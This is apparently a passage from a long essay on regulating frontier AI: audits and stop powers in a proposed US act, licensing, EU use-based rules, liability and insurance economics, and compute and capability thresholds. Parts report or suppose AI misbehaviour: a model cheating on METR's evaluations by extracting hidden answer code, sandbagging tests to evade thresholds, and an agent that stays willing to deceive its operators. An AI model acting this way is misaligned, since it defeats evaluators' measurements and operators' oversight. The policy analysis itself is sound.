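The bill's licenses would go to the verifiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant a license after checking an applicant's independence and methods. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the June draft's audits as a large expansion of those in the Illinois bill.

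At least every six months, the verifier reports whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If the verifier finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer can keep selling its models during this time. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

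The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. An order may apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could limit the drug-discovery agent's scope without requiring a permit, by letting it go on proposing molecules but forbidding the developer to offer it for running computer networks.

The orders are short-lived. The first is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must justify the order at the hearing. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding that the danger still exists. Courts can't review a provisional order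 until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds.

This procedure would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the President, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials repeated June's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, citing such a risk, Anthropic could ask a court to stop them. Officials might avoid this by giving another reason, such as the risk that a foreign government would gain access to the models.

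The bill is still changing. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws it targets (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by December 1 (Politico, cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

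### A power to stop and a duty to ask

Suppose thirty frontier models are ready for release in one year and the responsible agency has the staff to examine ten. The other twenty would have to wait for examination under model approval, but could go on sale without it under the Frontier Act.

An approval law and a power to stop models also differ in who bears the burden of proof. An applicant for approval must show that its model is safe enough, whereas an official who wants to stop a model must show that it is dangerous. For many models, the tests are too poor to show either. These models would be held back under an approval law but allowed under a stop power, so the choice between the two matters most when the least is known about a model's safety.

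Inaction still matters after an official has acted. An emergency order lapses if the Secretary does nothing further, so the developer can resume, whereas a developer whose permit is about to expire has to stop unless the authority acts.

A permission requirement and a stop power can be similar in practice, depending on their details. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty draft, for example, treats thirty days of silence as approval, which turns permission into notice with a waiting period. A stop power could also include a waiting period, by requiring developers to announce a release sixty days ahead. The Frontier Act has no such requirement, and a developer may publish its report on the day of the release.

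A stop power also works only for the events that the law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But it covers systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

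### Learning before deciding

The best argument for company duties is that they can start now and improve as people learn more. An approval law needs a standard for passing, and nobody can yet write a complete one for a general-purpose model. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, regulators might spend years enforcing tests that developers had learned to pass. A bad approval test can also keep a useful medical model off the market for a year, which is worse than the staff time wasted on a bad reporting rule.

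Duties also produce the information that a later approval law would need. Under the Frontier Act, the government would get incident reports and, usually every three months, a summary of the risks from the models that each large developer uses internally. An official who saw only applications for release would learn nothing about those models.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praise the bill for keeping technical methods out of the statute. Verifiers would compete and refine their tests, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of any verifier whose methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year.

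The bill is less adaptable than its supporters suggest, because the Under Secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, as assumed earlier, a model trained a year from now with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations would match one at the threshold today. Its developer might have no duties, and only Congress could extend the duties to that developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan found the same weakness in SB 1047. A trigger based only on spending would avoid some of it.

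CSIS describes the states as test beds for federal law, and California's experiment is the furthest along of the three. But its law, SB 53, has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether published plans change what developers do.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The main objection is that a developer can disclose that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, as it could under Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938. If the developer publishes the weights, the Secretary can serve an emergency order the next day. But that order binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, not others who have already downloaded the weights.

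Defenders can reply that these laws require more than disclosure, because a large developer must also follow its own plan. If the plan rules out releasing such a model without safeguards, doing so is illegal. This constrains the company, but the company writes the plan and can change it. The Frontier Act gives it thirty days after a significant change to publish its reasons, so it could weaken the plan and release the model before explaining why. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit how much it could weaken the plan, and a very large developer's verifier would probably object but could not block the release.

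One safety group thought the June draft of the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" put trade secrets at risk. Other safety groups supported the audits (the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reported NetChoice's objection).

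The seriousness of the objection depends on how the developer releases its model. When the model stays on the developer's own servers, an order can stop its use within hours, so company duties combined with a power to order a stop are a reasonable substitute for approval, unless a catastrophe could happen in those hours. They are a poor substitute when the developer publishes the weights. A legislature could meet much of the objection by requiring a waiting period before anyone publishes a frontier model's weights, so that officials could block publication if necessary. Officials would then have to examine the model during that period, which is most of the work of approving it.

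### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are close to the duties the Frontier Act would impose. The companies could begin on the day they signed, while the bill was still in committee.

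But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026). If a signatory dismissed its auditor after a bad report, it would break a promise, but no court could make it hire a new auditor. Under the Frontier Act, the attorney general could sue a large developer that had no auditor, and a judge could order it to comply. The accord also doesn't cover companies beyond its six signatories, however capable their models are, or require anyone to stop a release.

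The states' laws don't depend on the accord or on Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but calls their scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House. In the meantime, California would still require a signatory that abandoned the accord to publish its safety framework and follow it.

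## The case for regulating uses and making developers pay for harm

California's law lets developers release what they like, but it puts duties on companies even if their models have never hurt anyone. Some critics think regulation should apply later than that. They would let anyone build a model without permission, restrict particular harmful uses, and make someone pay when a system causes damage. The hypothetical drug-discovery developer could train and sell its agent without filing any forms. If the agent later brought down a laboratory's network, the laboratory could sue.

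### Licenses that nobody can enforce

In May 2023 Sam Altman told senators that he favored licensing. Less than a month later, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued against it in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They point out that a malicious developer can ignore a licensing law. To catch such developers, officials would have to watch data centers and investigate customers who used a lot of computation. As training gets cheaper, officials would have to watch more and smaller customers, in more countries.

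As evidence, they cite the falling cost of training. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models in mid-2023, was trained on 384 chips over 60 days, and they put the cost at under $1 million. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate holds only near the bottom of that price range. Thousands of organizations could afford even the higher figure.

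Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a license for the most powerful models would help for a few years at most. How long depends heavily on how fast costs fall. The invented developer's training run cost about $340 million. If costs fall by about 42 percent a year, as they did for image classifiers, the same capability will cost $1 million in nearly eleven years. If they fall by two-thirds a year, that will take just over five years.

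Events since 2023 partly support them. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released less than two years after GPT-4, was better than GPT-4 at mathematics and coding but used too little computation to need a license under a threshold of 10²⁵. Supporters of licensing can accept this and still argue that, if a new model can find unknown flaws in software, a two-year delay gives people time to fix them before criminals have an equally good model. The argument is stronger against licensing as a permanent barrier than against licensing as a way to gain time.

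Kapoor and Narayanan also object that licensing would leave advanced AI to a handful of companies. If thousands of applications use the same model, one security flaw exposes them all. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, they might all reject the same person. A few providers would decide what chatbots may discuss, and could influence users' opinions. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits develop and test the best models.

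These two objections are slightly in tension, because a license that nobody can enforce wouldn't keep competitors out. They can both be true if universities and small companies obey the law and criminals don't. Narayanan and Kapoor don't settle in the post what should replace licensing, but they weren't against all rules. Later that month, they argued in *AI policy*, their collection of posts, that generative AI companies must publish transparency reports.

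### The Foundation's reply to a ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, defends the freedom to build AI on economic grounds. Its president, Daniel Castro, issued the statement *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. Castro argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He calls the benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress. He also expects China to keep building, so he thinks an American ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

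The point about China is serious for any country acting alone. Castro's comparison of benefits and risks is weaker. The tangible benefits come from existing systems, which a ban on superintelligence need not take away. The ban would deprive people of the benefits of future systems, but those are as much a prediction as the risks are. ITIF is arguing against a ban, and its reasons are much weaker against a law that requires a developer to provide test results before a release.

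### The EU's rules on purposes

The European Union's AI Act is the leading example of a law that regulates uses. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on the model, but most of its other rules depend on what a system is for. The Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever the providers are established, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reprints the amended text. A company that builds a hiring tool but never sells or uses it therefore has none of the Act's duties for hiring tools.

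The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, delayed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table gives the dates after that change.

| Category | Examples | Who checks before sale | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; inferring employees' emotions at work | No one; the practice is illegal | February 2, 2025, with two more bans from December 2, 2026 |
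| High-risk uses that the Act lists | Ranking job applicants, grading exams, judging who gets credit | Usually the provider itself | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices, lifts | An outside body, where product law requires one | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
| Most other uses | Spam filters, video games | No one | No high-risk duties |

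The two new bans cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider therefore defines the scope, and for most of the listed uses it also assesses its own compliance. It has to manage risks, keep technical records and logs, and make sure that people can oversee the system. It then checks the system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and registers the system. No official has to approve the file before the sale. A provider whose system falls in a listed area may also conclude that the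 system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as the provider documents why.

This is mostly a scope limit without a permit, but some biometric systems need an outside assessment. Police also generally need a scope permit, in the form of authorization from a judge or an independent authority, each time they want to use live facial recognition in a public place.

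A system's scope matters most when someone changes it. A provider that gives a high-risk system a new purpose must reassess it. Under Article 25, a customer who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then help by providing information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

A permit forbids every change of purpose that its holder hasn't cleared, whereas the Act regulates only the changes that the EU has decided matter. The drug-discovery agent, for example, might start outside the Act, which exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research. The exemption ends when the laboratory has the agent run its computer networks, but the laboratory still needs no assessment, because managing an ordinary company network isn't on the high-risk list. If the agent is then asked to rank applicants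 for a chemist's job, the laboratory becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must complete all the paperwork described above once those rules apply.

That saves a lot of work, but the list has to contain the right uses. A legislature worried about agents with administrators' passwords would have to add that use to the list, ideally before the first serious accident.

### Shavell's four conditions

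Liability doesn't need a list of regulated uses, because a court can award damages for a use that no legislator thought of. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that whether liability works better than a safety rule depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

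Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because a developer knows its model better than an official does and can choose precautions to match. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) supposes that a regulator can't tell companies apart and must set one standard for all. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. But regulation has the advantage when officials know something that companies don't. For instance, intelligence agencies might know which foreign hackers are trying to steal model weights, and a developer that underestimates those hackers will take too little care even if it expects to be held liable for a theft.

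The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on whether victims can trace the harm. Shavell mentions health and environmental risks, where the damage may be spread over many people or hard to connect with its source. The same is true of a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty. Few of those applicants will find out, and hardly any will hire a lawyer. A network failure is much easier to take to court, because there is one victim, a large loss and a log of what the agent did.

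Liability also costs less to administer. Shavell (2012) points out that officials normally check compliance with a regulation whether or not anyone is hurt, while a court examines a company's care only after harm. Suppose 1,000 laboratories use the agent and ten have an accident. A regulator would inspect all 1,000, but courts would hear only ten cases. Even if a trial cost fifty times as much as an inspection, the trials would cost half as much in total as the inspections.

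Shavell concludes from the four conditions that the existing division between liability and regulation is broadly sensible. Liability covers most everyday accidents, and governments directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. AI causes both kinds of harm, which differ most in whether the responsible party can pay for them.

### A developer worth less than the damage

The case for prior approval relied partly on the fact that a court can take no more than a company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a man with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm, and argues that such people start too many risky activities as well as taking too little care. Shavell's 1983 model puts the limit in a formula. The developer chooses its spending on precautions, *x*, to make this total as small as possible:

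x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as the developer spends more. *q* is the chance that someone sues afterward, *h* is the harm, and *y* is what the developer owns. The last term means the developer pays for the harm or hands over everything it has, whichever is less.

In a hypothetical example, an accident would do $100 billion of damage. Its probability is 1 percent without precautions, and spending *x* million dollars on them reduces it to 0.1 / (10 + *x*). Society's expected cost is the spending plus the expected damage.

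| What the developer faces | It spends | Chance of an accident | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay the full $100 billion | $90 million | 0.1% | $190 million |
| It owns $4 billion and victims will certainly sue | $10 million | 0.5% | $510 million |
| It owns $4 billion and the chance of a lawsuit is one in four | Nothing | 1% | $1 billion |
| It owns $500 million and victims will certainly sue | Nothing | 1% | $1 billion |

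In the last row, even the expected damage of $1 billion is more than the developer owns. The developer spends nothing on precautions, although spending $90 million would prevent $900 million of expected damage.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a company can escape liability by being careful enough. In the example, if courts treat $90 million as proper care, a developer worth $25 billion or more will spend that much. Under strict liability, a developer worth exactly $25 billion would spend only $40 million. But a negligence rule requires courts to know what proper care is, and for a frontier model even expert witnesses may not know.

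An official who knew the right figure could solve the problem for the $4 billion developer by requiring $90 million of precautions. According to Shavell's 1983 model, liability alone is best when companies can pay in full and will certainly be sued. When they have very little to lose, regulation alone works as well as regulation and liability together. In between, the best policy is usually a lower standard for everyone, with liability giving the riskier companies a reason to do more. The model therefore supports letting developers build without permission only when they could pay for the harm they might cause.

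### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI because it deals directly with the central problem. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

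Weil agrees that current American law is inadequate. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that victims have to prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) only within tight limits. He would replace negligence with strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible has to pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions.

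Strict liability alone doesn't help when the damage is too large to pay for. In the same essay in the magazine Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from cases like this, where compensation isn't feasible (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*).

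He proposes making developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, and that accident is a sign of a much larger danger, the court would add punitive damages for the larger danger. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

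Take the developer worth $4 billion again. It could never pay $96 billion of the $100 billion. Suppose there are fifty near misses for every catastrophe, and precautions reduce both equally. The court would then set

Punitive damages per near miss = $96 billion / 50 = $1.92 billion

The developer can pay that. If only one of the two events happens, its expected bill equals the full expected damage at any level of precautions, so it will now spend the $90 million that society wants. But with only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages would have to be $9.6 billion, more than twice what the developer owns. It can pay the full charge only if near misses are at least 24 times as common as catastrophes.

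The ratio would have to be far higher for human extinction. If each of 8.2 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the loss is about 82,000 times the wealth of a developer worth $1 trillion, so near misses would have to be about 82,000 times as common as extinction. That would be impossible if the chance of extinction were anywhere near 10 percent, because no system of damages can make a company expect to pay more than it has.

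American courts would also have to accept the awards. If the near miss did $20 million of damage, a $1.92 billion award would be 96 times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. Weil wants to expand what courts can award, but it isn't clear how far a statute could do that.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that liability also has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents that reveal the danger. It can't easily deal with a race between companies either. If one company's progress makes its rivals hurry and take less care, a court couldn't sensibly make the first company pay for what the rivals do.

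A developer might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without becoming any less likely to cause a catastrophe. For example, it might train its agent to stay out of customers' firewalls, while the agent remains just as willing to deceive its operators when the stakes are higher. Weil accepts this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make damages depend heavily on how much preventing that type of accident also reduces the catastrophic risk. Damages should be high if halving the accidents halves the risk, but there is little reason to add any if the risk stays the same. This is the right test, but nobody has the data to apply it, so a jury would hear experts disagree about whether a firewall accident was a step toward disaster or an ordinary software bug.

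### Insurance before release

Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his February talk describes requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Developers may not buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for a $100,000 policy would cover harm that the man with $30,000 would never have to pay for anyway.

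Suppose the law requires the $4 billion developer to insure the whole $100 billion. A fair premium is $1 billion without precautions and $100 million with $90 million of precautions, so the precautions save the developer a net $810 million. But if the insurer can't see the precautions, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does. The developer then spends nothing on them, which is worse than the $10 million it would have spent uninsured. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant whose insurer can't tell how well the operators are trained. A frontier developer is probably harder to inspect than a nuclear plant, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base a price on.

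Compulsory insurance also brings back prior permission, because an insurer can block a model's release by refusing to cover it. The developer might find another insurer, an option it wouldn't have with a government office, but it has no right to a policy and perhaps nowhere to appeal a refusal. The government would also need someone to measure the dangerous capabilities that determine how much cover each model needs.

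A simpler rule would let only companies with large assets build frontier models. Shavell objects that asset requirements shut out people who could pay for the harm they should expect to cause, though not for the worst case. In his example, a chemical plant has expected losses of $100,000, but its owner would need $2 million in assets to open it. In AI, such a rule would favor the largest companies, and Kapoor and Narayanan object to licensing partly for the same reason.

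### Frequent accidents and rare catastrophes

Liability works best for harm that happens often, has a clear cause and costs no more than the developer can pay. Suppose each of the twenty laboratories has a 5 percent chance per year of losing records worth $2 million because of the agent. The developer would pay for one such loss a year on average. If a $500,000 safeguard would prevent half of these losses, it would save the developer $1 million a year, so the developer will install it even if no official knows about it. After a few years, an insurer would have enough claims to set a sensible price for coverage. Rules on uses can cover many of the frequent harms that victims don't notice, such as unfair rejections by hiring tools.

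Neither tool does much about a rare catastrophe. A list of high-risk uses won't stop a system from causing a disaster during ordinary use or before it goes on sale. Liability deters too little when the developer can't pay for the harm. Weil's proposal reduces this problem if many smaller accidents come first and courts can recognize which ones matter. Castro would probably answer that laws shouldn't restrict useful systems based on predictions. That is reasonable if the predictions are wrong, but it gives developers no reason to prepare in case they come true.

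Shavell's other remedies for people who can't pay damages include direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. An executive who isn't deterred by damages the company could never pay might still fear prison, and the Sanders-Casar bill relies partly on that fear. But if officials can prosecute only after the damage, the threat won't deter an executive who believes the model is safe.

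## What can the law measure: compute, capability, purpose or company size?

A prosecutor who wants to act before an AI system causes damage has to prove something other than damage, such as that a training run was too large or that a model can do something the law forbids. Every regulatory tool except liability depends on a fact like this. The main candidates are the compute used in training, the model's capabilities, its purpose, and the size of the company behind it. Ideally, officials would know the fact before training starts, outsiders could check it, and developers couldn't manipulate it. It would also correspond to the danger and stay useful for years.

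| Question | Compute | Capability | Purpose | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials know it before training? | Yes, from the plan | Only as a forecast | Only what the developer declares | Yes, from budgets |
| Can an outsider check it? | Partly; the figures come from the developer | Yes, with access to the model, but results depend on the set-up | The declaration, yes; the real use only from logs | Yes, from audited accounts |
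| How could a company game it? | Copy a larger model's answers, or let a smaller model reason for longer | Test badly, or train a model that does worse when tested | Describe a general tool as a narrow one | Split the company, or build on another company's model |
| Does it follow the danger? | Roughly | Most closely | Yes, for harms that depend on the setting | Loosely |
| How fast does it go stale? | Probably within a few years | The tests do, in months or years | Slowly, but new uses appear | Slowly for finding the leaders, fast for a fixed level of danger |

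### How fast a compute threshold goes stale

A developer has to book chips before training a model, so it knows in advance roughly how much computation the run will take. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous systems before they exist, though imperfectly.

No one knows where to set a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

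Any fixed number also means less each year. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later. A developer could then match a model that once met the American reporting threshold with a training run barely above the European threshold.

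Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (margin of error 4.5 to 14.3 months), which implies a *g* of about 2.7. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 based on many benchmarks. The highest estimate, about 60, is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the agreement with a limit of 10²⁴.

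| Yearly gain | What 10²⁶ operations becomes after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 28 months |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it tracks the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach each level of capability. A company that arrives late can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs, so it may need much less compute than the leader would need to repeat its own work. This faster rate is probably the relevant one for a reporting threshold, which lets the leaders keep going. Under a strict ceiling, the leaders stop and there is less to copy, so the lower estimates seem more likely to apply.

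A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better methods may have cut the compute needed for small training runs only 20-fold over a decade, while an earlier estimate put the total gain for the same period at 22,000-fold. At the scale of 2023 models, 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move to one network design, the transformer. A legal limit that automatically fell by two-thirds every January could be too strict for years and then suddenly far too loose. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, accepts that efficiency improves several times over each year but warns against trusting the specific numbers. A legislature would do better to let an agency adjust the limit after testing recent models.

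Critics disagree about whether compute thresholds should rise or fall over time. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so if that growth continues, a threshold set at the frontier today will be at 4 percent of the frontier in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such a threshold will end up covering ordinary models and waste officials' time. *The Closing Window* (2026) says thresholds must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below them. The right direction depends on the law's goal. The threshold should rise if the law is meant to find the most capable models of the day, but it should fall if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of circulation. The Frontier Act lets officials only raise the threshold, which suits the goal of finding the most capable models.

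Lowering the threshold can't work forever. *The Closing Window* gives the example of a dangerous model trainable on a single consumer chip, which would probably make compute-based rules unworkable. An H100, a data-center chip, performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year at half its peak speed. If the number of operations needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a single H100 could complete what is now a 10²⁶-operation run within a year, starting about eight years from now. If the number fell sixfold each year, that would be possible in about five years.

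### Capability that training compute misses

Some improvements need little or no extra training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in a single pass. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match it by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. A law that measures training compute would then count only a hundredth as much compute for the same ability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that longer reasoning has limits, and that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation without substantial new research.

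That paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would also cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. But most new frontier models reason at length, so the lower threshold would soon be the only one that mattered.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is another way under a threshold. Suppose the invented developer's model writes 10¹² tokens of solved chemistry problems, which takes 10²⁴ operations. A model a tenth the size then trains on them, which takes

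6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ operations

Even if the law counts both steps, the total of 1.3 × 10²⁴ is about an eighth of the EU threshold. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it might come close in chemistry.

Tools and supporting software also add capability, but measures of training compute don't include them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model that used more training compute. They also raise two questions that a definition of training compute would have to settle. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does that use count as training? If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built on that design?

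Officials also rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's earlier paper, compares the rules of three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that none has an independent technical way to check whether a developer reported its compute accurately or disclosed every run. Ansari concludes that a compute threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine but can't govern what happens after training. That seems right, since a threshold can identify many dangerous models early even if it misses some.

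### Three readings for one model

A capability trigger avoids most of these loopholes because it applies regardless of how the model got its ability. But it requires a reliable test, and those were hard to find in 2026.

In June, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts (METR, 2026).

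| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the test to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when you put on boots.

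Suppose a law required approval for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule and covered under the other two, and even under the usual rule the interval around its estimate extends above and below 24 hours. The law would have to specify how to score cheating, and the right choice might depend on the law's aim. A stolen answer is a failure if the law is about automating office work, but if it is about cyberattacks, getting into hidden files may be the ability that officials are looking for.

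METR still concluded that Sol didn't reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An official deciding whether a company may sell a product would need access that the company can't withdraw.

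### The same weights, 62.7 or 99.9 percent

On September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. Its Standard set-up is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between turns and compressing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

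| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have moved a system to a higher level of concern once it scored 80 percent on certain benchmarks. If this benchmark had been one of them, Astra would have met the threshold in every Provider Adapter run but in no Standard run.

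The two set-ups are also easy to confuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's score on the Standard set-up, 7.8 percent.

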